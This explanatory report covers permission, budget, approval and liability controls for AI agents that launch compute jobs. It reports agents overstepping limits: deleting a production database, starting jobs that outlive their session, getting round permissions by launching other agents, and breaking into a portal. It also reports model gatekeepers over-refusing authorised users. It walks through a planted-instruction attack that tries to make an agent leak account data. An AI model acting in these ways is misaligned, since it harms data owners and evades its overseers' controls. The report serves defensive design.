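An agent that can both read private data and contact the outside world can leak that data, even if each permission is reasonable on its own. Silverlock addresses this with the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when the agent requests protected data. The agent doesn't get them back until someone authorises a new task.

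His example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night:

1. The task starts with a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The agent may fetch a report from the company's payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support service, and post a summary to the finance team's channel.
2. The agent requests the payment report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
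3. The platform removes access to the processor and its support service. The harness stops any work that relied on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. If any part of the system fails to confirm the change, the agent never receives the report.
4. The agent receives the report and reads the ledgers.
5. A note in one ledger, planted by an attacker, tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the harness refuses. The network would also refuse a direct connection to the same address.
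6. A trusted program checks the result of the comparison and stores it under an identifier. The agent can post only the result with that identifier, in a fixed format of totals and a status, with no free text.

The attack fails even though the model obeys it. In step 3, the permissions must change before the report reaches the model, or the agent could send the report out before the new limits applied. The limits also cover any helper agents working on the same task, so the agent can't ask one of them to send the data.

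Data could still leak if an attacker controlled the finance channel, if the fixed format were too loose, or if the machine had a connection outside the system's control. The design can also block legitimate work. The agent is allowed to contact support about certain exceptions, but it will often discover them only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost access to support. Someone has to authorise a new task to report the problem.

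### Controlling network traffic

Egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or sandbox. The safest default is to block all egress except to listed destinations. A training job might need only the dataset's host, a package index and the platform's API. These rules should be enforced outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them, and should cover every program the agent starts.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved destinations doesn't control what it does there. An agent that can download code from a public code-hosting site may also be able to upload private files there, to an attacker's account. Most traffic is encrypted, so network controls can usually check the address but not whether the agent is reading or writing. An intermediate server, called a proxy, can decrypt and inspect the traffic and allow only downloads.

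A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy checks the request, adds the credential and forwards the request to the service. It also removes any secrets from the reply before passing it back to the agent. An agent that searches the disk for a credential, as the PocketOS agent did, won't find one, and planted instructions can't make the agent reveal the credential because it has never seen it.

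The agent can still misuse a credential it doesn't hold. If the proxy adds a powerful credential to every request for Railway's API, a request to delete a volume will succeed. So either the proxy must check the operation as well as the address, or the credential must be limited to a narrow set of operations. The proxy must also match each credential to the right destination, since it could otherwise send the secret to an attacker's server. And because the proxy holds the credentials of many agents, a break-in at the proxy would be much worse than one in a single sandbox.

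### Limits on spending, time and machines

A cap on each job's GPUs or running time doesn't limit the total bill unless the number of jobs is also capped. Suppose each job may use two GPUs for up to ten hours, at $3 per GPU-hour. One job can cost at most $60, but an agent that starts 50 of them can spend $3,000. If the two-GPU limit instead applies to all the agent's jobs together, the agent can spend at most $6 an hour.

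An agent can also run up costs in ways that a single limit doesn't cover. AWS's gateway for agents, AgentCore, can cap each user's requests, the tokens that models process, and how long connections stay open, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call uses many requests, while one that reasons at length may use many tokens in few requests. A long research session can hold a connection open with little traffic.

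An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold, but it can come too late, as in the DN42 case. A hard stop prevents further spending. Some products let the customer choose between them. Speakeasy's *Per-person spend budgets, Claude Opus 5 as the default model* (2026) announced rules that can either warn people who exceed their budget or block them.

Modal's *Budgets* describes hard monthly caps for the workspace and for each environment. If the workspace has a budget of $50, an agent's environment has $30 and the production environment has $40, the workspace can reach its cap while both environments are still below theirs. An agent that spends its full $30 leaves only $20 for production, so the company should set the agent's budget low enough to leave production what it needs. Environment budgets also don't count some charges, such as storage.

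A monthly cap is not enough for many agents, because an agent can use the month's budget in an hour. A limit for each task would stop the overspending sooner. Stopping a job as soon as it reaches a cap can also waste money. If a ten-hour training run reaches its cap after nine hours, the customer pays for nine hours and may lose all the work since the last checkpoint. A platform could avoid this by reserving the job's maximum cost at the start and refusing any job that the remaining budget doesn't cover.

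In December, AWS previewed dollar limits for Bedrock, its service for calling AI models (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026; Faisal, *AWS re:Invent*, 2026). These limits apply to spending on models, so they wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from renting machines.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the platform takes a database or disk out of service immediately but keeps the data for a fixed period so the owner can restore it. Railway now keeps it for 48 hours. The agent must not be able to shorten this period, because it may do so when a "deleted" disk still appears to be in its way. The platform should notify a person of the deletion, because an agent that believes the deletion was correct won't ask for the data back.

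A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent can be too short. The PocketOS agent deleted its database on a Friday, and if nobody had noticed until Monday, such a delay would already have expired. A longer delay uses more storage and can conflict with a customer's duty to erase personal data promptly, so a week may suit a production database better than a temporary test copy.

Delayed deletion also doesn't help when an agent empties a database without deleting its disk, or overwrites good data with bad. The owner then needs an earlier snapshot or a log of changes to rebuild the data.

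### When should a person approve an action?

AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions. On a compute platform, these include permanently deleting data, publishing private files and sending messages to customers. Large purchases also count, because the customer may not get the money back. Silverlock also proposes that people approve new task templates, since one careful decision covers many later runs.

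A person doesn't need to approve each file read or test in a sandbox. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think constant reviews defeat the purpose of automation, because the agents are always waiting. People also stop paying attention when they are asked too often. Silverlock compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people learned to click through it.

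Silverlock gives no figures for how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them, and a high approval rate wouldn't prove that they do. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve only two fewer than someone who approves everything unread. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a test request that any attentive reviewer would refuse but that does no harm if approved. It could also measure how long people take to respond, since nobody can check a 200-line script in one second.

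What the approver sees matters as much as how often the question comes. "Allow the agent to clean up storage?" is nearly useless. A better request would be:

```
Delete volume "bookings-live" (production, 240 GB)
Used by:      the reservations service, active now
Recoverable:  for 48 hours, until Sunday 14:10
Requested by: agent-X, for Maria, task "fix staging login"
```

A reviewer can now easily notice the mismatch between the production volume and the staging task. The platform should supply these facts from its own records, because an agent that has confused the two systems will describe the action incorrectly. Approval should also cover only this volume, for a limited time. In Silverlock's model, approval can't raise the task's ceiling, so an agent can't persuade a tired reviewer to give it new powers.

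### Automatic classifiers

A classifier, usually a second model, can replace some approvals by judging whether each action is safe and then allowing it, blocking it or passing it to a person. Silverlock describes a related design at Google, Beyond Zero, which uses a reasoning engine for each permission decision.

A classifier responds quickly and can assess situations that no rule covers. But it makes mistakes, and the text that misled the agent may mislead the classifier too. Giving the classifier the proposed action without the agent's explanation could reduce this risk, but would also remove information about why the action might be reasonable.

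Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. A person then has to review about 109 actions instead of 10,000, but the classifier misses one harmful action. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a wasted hour of GPU time, but not if it is the loss of the only customer database. Classifiers therefore work best combined with a fixed ceiling on what the agent can do, which limits the damage from the actions they miss.

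### What does AWS Greenlight prove?

AWS released Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. It uses automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. AWS already uses automated reasoning for tasks such as checking whether a storage area is open to the internet, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

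A team first selects materials such as its procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Greenlight then looks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the harness checks each tool call against the finished rules. The agent can use only the tools and network destinations that the team has allowed.

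A year before Greenlight, AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a control that checks an agent's calls outside the agent. AWS designed the control's rule language, Cedar, so that software could analyse the rules. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Greenlight also examines every order in which an agent might call its tools, lets a rule depend on what has already happened in the task, and finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

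For example, a company might forbid an agent from sending customer files to outsiders. It blocks email after the agent has opened a customer file, but forgets that the agent can also save files to a folder that outside partners can read. Tests might miss this gap, because an agent with ten tools can use them in a million different sequences in a six-step task. A solver, a program that works through the logic, can consider every sequence without running each one. It would find the gap if the rules include the fact that outsiders can read the folder.

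The proof depends on that description. CBINEWS reports several limits that Dickson found in AWS's own documentation:

- The analysis assumes that tools do what they report. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't detect it.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or the tool call includes this information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings.
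- The permission check covers the gateway that the customer names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one.
- Some questions produce no answer.

A gateway rule against deleting production volumes would have protected PocketOS only if the deletion request had gone through the gateway and the gateway could identify the volume as production. The agent made its request directly, so it would have bypassed the gateway. Greenlight's default block on network destinations might still have stopped the request, but only if the agent was running in a sandbox that enforced the block and nobody had approved Railway's address.

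A proof also can't show that the rules are the right ones. If a company means to limit refunds to $100 but approves a rule with a limit of $1,000, Greenlight will reliably enforce the $1,000 limit. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, points out that some instructions are hard to turn into precise rules. "Use good judgement with upset customers" is harder to state precisely than a refund limit.

Greenlight doesn't really solve the problem in Garman's calculation either. Blocking a bad call prevents harm, but the agent still has to find another way to finish the task. Early users such as Delta Air Lines have described plans for Greenlight but haven't yet published results. The logic is a good reason to trust Greenlight on precise rules about tool calls, but there is little evidence so far of how well it handles the rest of a company's work.

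### Objections to strict limits

The most common complaint about tight limits is that they stop useful work. Silverlock concedes that a broad Trust Ratchet policy will block harmless actions along with harmful ones. He proposes reviewing blocked requests and unused permissions, then adjusting the template for future tasks. A person has to judge each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may be needed in an emergency. Modal's approach is instead to give the agent generous permissions where nothing is irreplaceable, such as in a test copy it can freely break, so that it rarely needs to ask for anything.

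Writing templates also takes time, and people who write permissions often make them too broad to avoid complaints later. According to Silverlock, a company needs only one template for each type of task, so a single template covers 365 nightly account checks a year. That works for routine jobs but is much less convincing for a coding agent whose user asks for something different every hour. A company could give such an agent one broad template for project work and keep narrow ones for tasks that touch customer data or production. Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules, which makes writing them faster, but someone who knows the business still has to check them.

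Actions that are each permitted can do harm in combination, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Trust Ratchet handles the most familiar case, reading private data and then sending it out, and Greenlight looks for similar combinations before the agent starts. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) also describes this search as a way to find gaps in a company's rules. But neither method can recognise a harmful combination unless the company has defined the result as forbidden.

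Permissions can also combine across tasks. An agent might save a private report to a shared folder during one task, and a later task with full network access might open it. Silverlock's design requires the platform to check a new task's files and saved memory before the task starts, and to apply the stricter limits if it can't classify them. Spending also adds up across tasks. Twenty tasks that each stay within a $240 limit can cost up to $4,800 in total, so the platform also needs a limit on total spending for the agent or its principal.

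## What are the risks when a model launches jobs for other people, and who answers for them?

A platform checks permissions when a request arrives, but a job can keep running for hours afterwards. If Maria asks an agent to list the files in a folder, she sees the result within a second, but a training run may still be going ten hours later, after the conversation and the agent's session have ended. The job needs credentials to fetch its data and save its results, and it costs money for as long as it runs. It executes code that the agent wrote and that Maria may never have read. It can also start more jobs or agents without anyone's approval.

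### Agents that already launch jobs

Modal's engineers use an agent to make customers' models run faster. According to Akshat Bubna, the agent launches a set of jobs that each try different settings (a sweep), measures the results with an Nvidia tool and adjusts the settings. It can also move a model from Nvidia's H200 processor to the newer B200, which affects the price as well as the speed.

Hugging Face's *harbor-hf* runs large benchmarks on machines the company rents out. The user lists the models and agents to compare, and for one type of benchmark a single detached job manages the rest. The project's page includes instructions to paste into a coding agent. They require the agent to check the expected duration and cost before any paid work, and to ask its user before changing anything on the remote service.

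Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two cases from the company's own research. In one, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found the cause. This took about two hours. Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days of human work. In the other, agents worked a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. By that score, the agents did far better than two human researchers had in a week, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

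Anthropic and Modal were using their own agents for their own work, so if an experiment had wasted $18,000, the company that set up the agent would have lost the money. The risks are harder to manage when one person asks for the work, another owns the data, and a third pays the bill.

### Borrowed authority

Suppose a university lab has one agent that everyone can message. The agent has access to all the lab's datasets, including patient records that only two researchers may use. A student without permission to use those records asks the agent to train a model on them and report what it finds. The agent submits the job under its own service user, the platform confirms that the service user may read the records, and the job runs. The student gets results from data they had no right to use, even though every check succeeded.

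Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, an early company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using.

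The lab's agent is in the same position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem by two conditions: the user may not access the resource, and the agent may. The solution is to require both permissions:

| Who is asking? | Public dataset | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Yes | No |
| The agent alone | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, for the student | Yes | No |

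When a student asks an agent to launch a job, the platform has to identify the student from their login, for example through a delegated credential, because anyone can type "I'm the head of the lab" into a chat. It also has to limit the job itself to the student's access rights. Otherwise the student could request a job on public data, and a script running with the agent's full credential could open patient records an hour later.

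Hardy preferred a different solution, which he called a capability. This is an object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't give the compiler one. In the lab, the student would pass the agent a reference to a dataset, and the job would receive only that reference.

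An agent can also get around its own permissions by launching another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sets up a second agent that has it. On a compute platform, the second agent might be a job running under a service user with more permissions. A platform can prevent this by never giving a job more permissions than whoever launched it has.

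Checking the requester's rights isn't always enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment goes through on a valid credential. The user might well have the right to make payments, so a check of the user's rights would allow it. The limits of the task, such as a capability ceiling, therefore have to follow the work from one agent to the next.

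Common software for building agents leaves these checks to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a tool call are acceptable. If a lab gives its agent a `submit_job` tool, for example, nothing checks by default which dataset the agent puts in the request.

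Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that checks each call a model makes against a list of approved values, a spending limit and other rules that the model can't change. In a simulated payment service, planted text led two inexpensive models to attempt a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", because it only checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, and such a value never is. ScopeGate's tests come from its developer, but the basic design is sound because planted text that changes the model's requests can't change the list of approved values. A shared agent would need a separate list for each person it serves.

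The choice of model also affects the risk. Mellafe Zuvic reports that 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. An agent that handles many small requests for a whole lab is likely to use a cheaper model.

### Several people, one agent

Checking the requester's rights is harder when several people share a conversation. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the message formats language models use normally have a single role for the user. In a group chat, the harness puts everyone's messages into that role and adds their names as ordinary text. The model has to keep track of who said what, and a participant can imitate another's name.

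Even with perfect labels, it may be unclear whose request a job is. Suppose Alice, who is allowed to use the patient records, suggests training on them, and the student, who isn't, replies, "Good idea, run it and post the results here." If the platform checks only Alice's permissions, the student will see the results. If it checks only the student's permissions, Alice can't do her own work in the shared chat.

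Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem and doesn't believe anyone can fully solve it today. He offers two cautious alternatives. The agent can keep each person's work separate, or it can use only what everyone present is allowed to see. Under the second, if a student joined a chat between the two researchers who are allowed to use the patient records, neither researcher could use those records in that chat. Saved answers can also leak information, because an agent might reuse a summary it prepared for Alice when it answers the student.

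Silverlock suggests labelling every piece of retrieved data with the rights under which the agent obtained it, and checking those labels again before anything reaches a reader. If the agent runs a job on that data, the job's output would need labels too. A model trained on patient records can sometimes reproduce parts of them, so the platform should restrict the model's files as tightly as the records. But keeping the label on everything derived from the data could also stop a lab from publishing a harmless average, so somebody has to decide when to remove it.

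A model is a poor substitute for these checks. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as gatekeepers for confidential information such as salaries. Simulated users, some of whom lied about their authority, asked for information over several rounds. These are three of the newer models' scores, out of 100:

| Model | Keeping information from unauthorised users | Helping authorised users |
|---|---|---|
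| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected nearly everything, but often failed to help people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was. The users and records were artificial, and real colleagues may lie less often. But a shared agent may run for months and have many more than ten chances to make a mistake.

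People who share an agent can also give it conflicting orders. If Alice tells it to stop a job and the student tells it to continue, the platform needs a rule for whose order applies, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how persuasive each message is. One option is to let anyone stop a job that uses their data or money, but require approval from the person who pays to extend it. Yang and colleagues warn against simply obeying the most senior person and recommend basing authority on ownership, consent and explicit delegation.

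### When jobs start more jobs

If one job starts three others, and each new job does the same until there are five generations after the first, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 jobs. With one GPU each at $3 an hour, they cost $1,092 an hour. A $240 limit on each job would be almost useless, since together the jobs could still spend $87,360.

With an inherited budget, each job's money comes out of the budget of the job that started it. Suppose the first job has $240, keeps a quarter and gives a quarter to each of the three jobs it starts. Each of those has $60 and divides it the same way. A job five generations below the first gets 23 cents, which buys less than five minutes on one GPU. Together, the jobs can never spend more than $240, however many there are. The platform has to deduct each share before the new job starts, because two jobs starting at the same moment could otherwise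 be given the same money.

Many tiny jobs can overload the platform's scheduler even if they stay within a budget, so the platform also needs a cap on the number of jobs in a family (a first job and all its descendants). If each job launches three more, a cap of 50 would allow the first job and the next three generations (40 jobs in total), but only ten of the 81 jobs in the fourth generation.

Stopping a family is harder than stopping a single job. If Maria cancels only the first job, the other 363 keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls agents left behind like this "orphaned instances". To find them, the platform has to record which job started each new job and give the whole family one identifier. A stop command should first block new jobs with that identifier, then cancel the existing ones. If it cancelled first, a job could start three more just before it was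 cancelled, and these wouldn't be on the list of jobs to cancel.

Some descendants may be on other platforms, where the command has no effect. Cancelling the credentials the family uses can prevent new requests there, but may not stop machines that are already running. It is safest to give a job credentials for other compute platforms only if it needs them.

### Jobs that nobody is watching

A machine can also keep running because the controller, the program that manages the work and should switch the machine off, has crashed. Suppose an agent starts a model on eight GPUs at 18:00 on Friday and the controller crashes a few minutes later. By 8:00 on Monday, the idle machines have cost $1,488.

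A lease prevents this by making the right to use a machine expire unless something renews it. The controller might renew a five-minute lease once a minute. If the controller crashes, the machine shuts down within five minutes, after about $2 of unnecessary use.

In harbor-hf, a watchdog job holds the lease on each inference endpoint, a group of machines that serves a model and keeps running until something turns it off. If the controller dies, the watchdog pauses the endpoint. The watchdog has to run separately from the controller, or the same crash could stop both. A lease update succeeds only if nobody has changed the lease in the meantime, so two controllers can't both take the same endpoint. Hugging Face counts a run as successful only after confirming that the endpoint is paused and no copy of the model is still available.

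Another scheduled job can restart a failed controller, but this could create duplicates if the original is just slow. Before starting a replacement, harbor-hf therefore checks that the old job has ended, its claim on the work has expired, the saved progress is intact, and the limits on attempts and spending allow another try.

Leases work less well for a long training run, which Maria may have detached so that it would continue without her or the agent. A fixed end time suits such a job better. Short leases can also interrupt good work when the network fails for a few minutes. And a lease won't stop a running agent that has misunderstood its task, because the agent will keep renewing it. Only a budget, a time limit or a person will stop that agent.

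### When the job does more than anyone asked

A short request can leave the size of a job open. Suppose Maria asks an agent to compare two models, each with three harnesses, on a benchmark of 100 tasks, which requires 600 trials. If the agent runs each trial six times for a more reliable result, as one of harbor-hf's examples does, the total is 3,600. Both plans are reasonable readings of her request, but the second costs about six times as much.

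The best remedy is to make the agent produce an exact plan before it spends anything. Harbor-hf can do this on the user's own computer, listing every combination it would run. It rejects plans that refer to "the latest version" of a program or dataset. Each item must have a fixed identifier, because otherwise somebody could change a script after the user approved it and before the job started.

But a fixed identifier shows only which code will run, and Maria may not know what that code does. She would find it more useful to see a summary of how many machines the job will use, which data it will read, where it will save the results, and who will be able to see them. As with approvals for single actions, these details should come from the platform rather than the agent where possible.

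Keeping results private at first also limits the damage. If Maria asks an agent to "share the model with the team", it might upload the model to a public page. Harbor-hf stores a run's records privately. It removes sensitive text and checks the files before the run can be published, which takes a separate command. A platform could apply the same rule to every job an agent starts, so that someone can catch a misunderstanding about the audience before the results become public.

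### What can a provider see of a harmful job?

A job can also do harm because its principal wants it to, for example by attacking a website or generating fraudulent messages. The provider knows which account started the job, how many machines it uses and for how long. It can usually also see how busy the processors are, how much data the job sends, and to which addresses. This is enough to detect some abuse, such as cryptocurrency mining, which often keeps processors constantly busy and contacts known addresses. The provider may also learn of an attack when the victims complain.

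The purpose of a job is much harder to see. A security team looking for flaws in its own software may run the same program as a criminal looking for flaws in someone else's. A provider could often inspect a customer's files, but contracts and privacy laws restrict this, and some machines encrypt their memory so that even the provider can't read it. A hospital training a model on patient records has good reason to want that protection. A customer can also split a project among several providers so that none sees all of it.

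The company that runs the agent's language model receives the user's request and much of the agent's plan, where the purpose may be obvious, but it may never see the machines that carry out the plan. Combining its records with the compute platform's would reveal more, but would greatly reduce privacy. It also wouldn't cover someone who runs an open model on their own hardware and rents machines only for the final step.

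Customer identity checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, and they give investigators a person or company to contact. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and in 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers do the same for foreign customers. The checks are most useful for large requests, since almost anyone can rent a single GPU somewhere without much scrutiny.

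When an agent calls the platform, an identity check reveals only the account holder, which may be a company that launches jobs for thousands of users. Such a check would have identified the Modal customer whose open endpoint a rogue agent used, but not whoever was behind the agent.

A platform could require companies whose agents launch jobs for customers to check those customers and attach a different identifier to each one's jobs. The platform could then block one abuser without blocking the company's other customers, and wouldn't need to collect everybody's name. This depends on the company's honesty, however, and an agent using a stolen account will pass every check. If an account that has never used more than two GPUs requests 1,000, the platform therefore has good reason to contact the customer again, even if the original check was thorough.

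### What computing centres allow

University and national computing centres have already had to settle some of these questions. Thousands of researchers share their machines, so a careless job can delay or damage other people's work. The centres' policies differ mainly on whether an agent may submit jobs without approval.

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is one of the strictest. An agent may not submit or change a job unless the user explicitly approves the action. Agents also may not repeatedly edit code, run it and evaluate the results without approval, or start other agents. The ban covers the kind of work that Modal and Anthropic describe. Instructions in a prompt don't count as human oversight. Staff may stop any job that looks like the work of an unsupervised agent, even before they know what the user intended.

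Arizona restricts agents because they can behave unpredictably and leave few clues about what they did. That is a fair concern on a shared machine, but the restriction is hard to enforce because the scheduler may receive the same command from an agent as from a person's script. The policy also restricts an agent that chooses the next experiment while allowing ordinary machine learning, which can include a conventional program that does much the same thing, though more predictably.

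The University of Southern California lets agents submit jobs, subject to software checks. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safety layer that the centre has installed for Claude Code and Codex. Before an agent submits a job, the user sees the script and can check the account and the requested machines. The software blocks heavy computation on login nodes, the shared machines that everyone uses to enter the system. It also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's data, even if the user's ordinary permissions would allow them. Staff tested the checks with hundreds of artificial commands and more than sixty realistic scenarios. But users can install their own copy of Codex, and the centre says a firm boundary also needs controls on the network and credentials.

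LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, relies more on its users. Its *AI agent guide* advises people to watch their agents, avoid running more than one, and keep the agent in a container. The guide also applies LUMI's ban on sharing credentials to agents, so researchers may let an agent on their own computer use LUMI, but may not give access to one hosted on a system they don't control. This rule makes it easier to tell who is responsible, but it excludes a growing number of agents that run only in the cloud.

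In the United States, NERSC, a national centre for scientific computing, also permits agents under the user's direction and recommends that any programs an agent starts inherit the limits of its sandbox. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), tells users not to let agents run commands automatically on shared systems, and warns that a loop of job submissions could use up much of a project's allocation. NCAR also provides a sample instruction file that tells the agent to show every job script to the user and wait. The file gives a model useful advice, but Arizona wouldn't accept it as a safeguard.

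USC's approach seems the best of these for routine research because it checks the actions that could affect other people and leaves the agent free to edit files and run small tests. Arizona's ban is easier to defend for a centre that lacks the staff to build and maintain such checks.

### Who is responsible?

The centres' rules generally hold a user responsible for what an agent does under the user's account. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's CHTC, for example, does not accept "The agent did it" as an excuse for deleted data or excessive use. Commercial platforms' terms usually hold customers responsible for activity in their accounts too.

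This is a sensible starting point because the user chose the agent and started it. But a contract between Maria and a platform settles only what they owe each other. If her job deletes a stranger's data, the stranger can still make a claim under ordinary law, because they never agreed to those terms.

An agent can't own money or appear in court, so courts look for a person or company behind it to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the laws of most US states, a program can also form a contract that no person has reviewed, so a customer can't count on avoiding a bill by showing that an agent rented the machines.

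At least four parties could share responsibility for a harmful job:

- The principal chooses the task, grants the agent's permissions and can refuse to use it. In the lab example, the lab is more to blame than the student if it gave everyone an agent with access to patient records.
- The agent's developer builds the harness, including any check on who is asking. A company that sells an agent for teams should expect people with different rights to use it.
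- The model's developer influences how often the agent misreads a request or obeys planted text, but may know nothing about the lab or its data.
- The platform enforces permissions and budgets, and may be the only party able to stop the machines.

One company can fill several of these roles. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent for its own purposes, so there was no separate customer to blame.

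Unless a special rule applies, an injured person usually has to show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Four companies may hold the relevant records, and each has a reason to blame the others. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies.

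The institute has drafted two template laws for US states. The first would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any responsible company. If a job caused $1 million of damage and the agent's small developer went bankrupt, the victim could collect all of it from the model's developer, if that developer was also responsible. The second law would make developers pay for catastrophic harm from their models even if they had been careful and the product had no defect. It wouldn't cover a lost database or a large bill, because those aren't catastrophes.

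Two proposals from members of the US Congress also address liability, though neither is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

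These proposals focus on the model's developer, which usually has more money than the agent's developer and can improve the model for all its users at once. They fit a case like the Medicare portal well but the lab's agent poorly, because a better model wouldn't necessarily know that the student lacked access. The lab or the agent's developer could have prevented that error with a simple check. If the model's developer had to pay for such mistakes, other companies would have less reason to add that check.

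### Should platforms have legal duties?

The strongest reason to give platforms legal duties is that only a platform can see every job in a family, refuse the next one and shut down machines whose controller has crashed. It can also build an inherited budget once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to build their own. Voluntary measures may also come late. Railway extended its deletion delay to the API only after PocketOS lost its database, and platforms that charge for machine time earn money from forgotten jobs.

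The main objection to making platforms liable is that they know too little about what their customers are doing. A platform that had to pay for every harmful job would have to inspect private work or turn away unusual customers. Security researchers might suffer first, since their work can look like an attack. Large companies could afford the inspections more easily than small platforms or university centres, and some centres would probably respond by banning agents altogether. Serious offenders could move to a provider in another country or use their own machines.

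Both arguments are persuasive, but they concern different duties. A platform can offer a hard spending limit, stop all of a job's descendants, record who launched what, and answer urgent abuse reports without understanding the job's purpose. It would be reasonable to require these measures of any large platform that lets agents start jobs, and to hold the platform responsible if they fail. A general duty to detect harmful purposes is much harder to justify, except when the platform has received specific evidence, such as a credible complaint, and done nothing.
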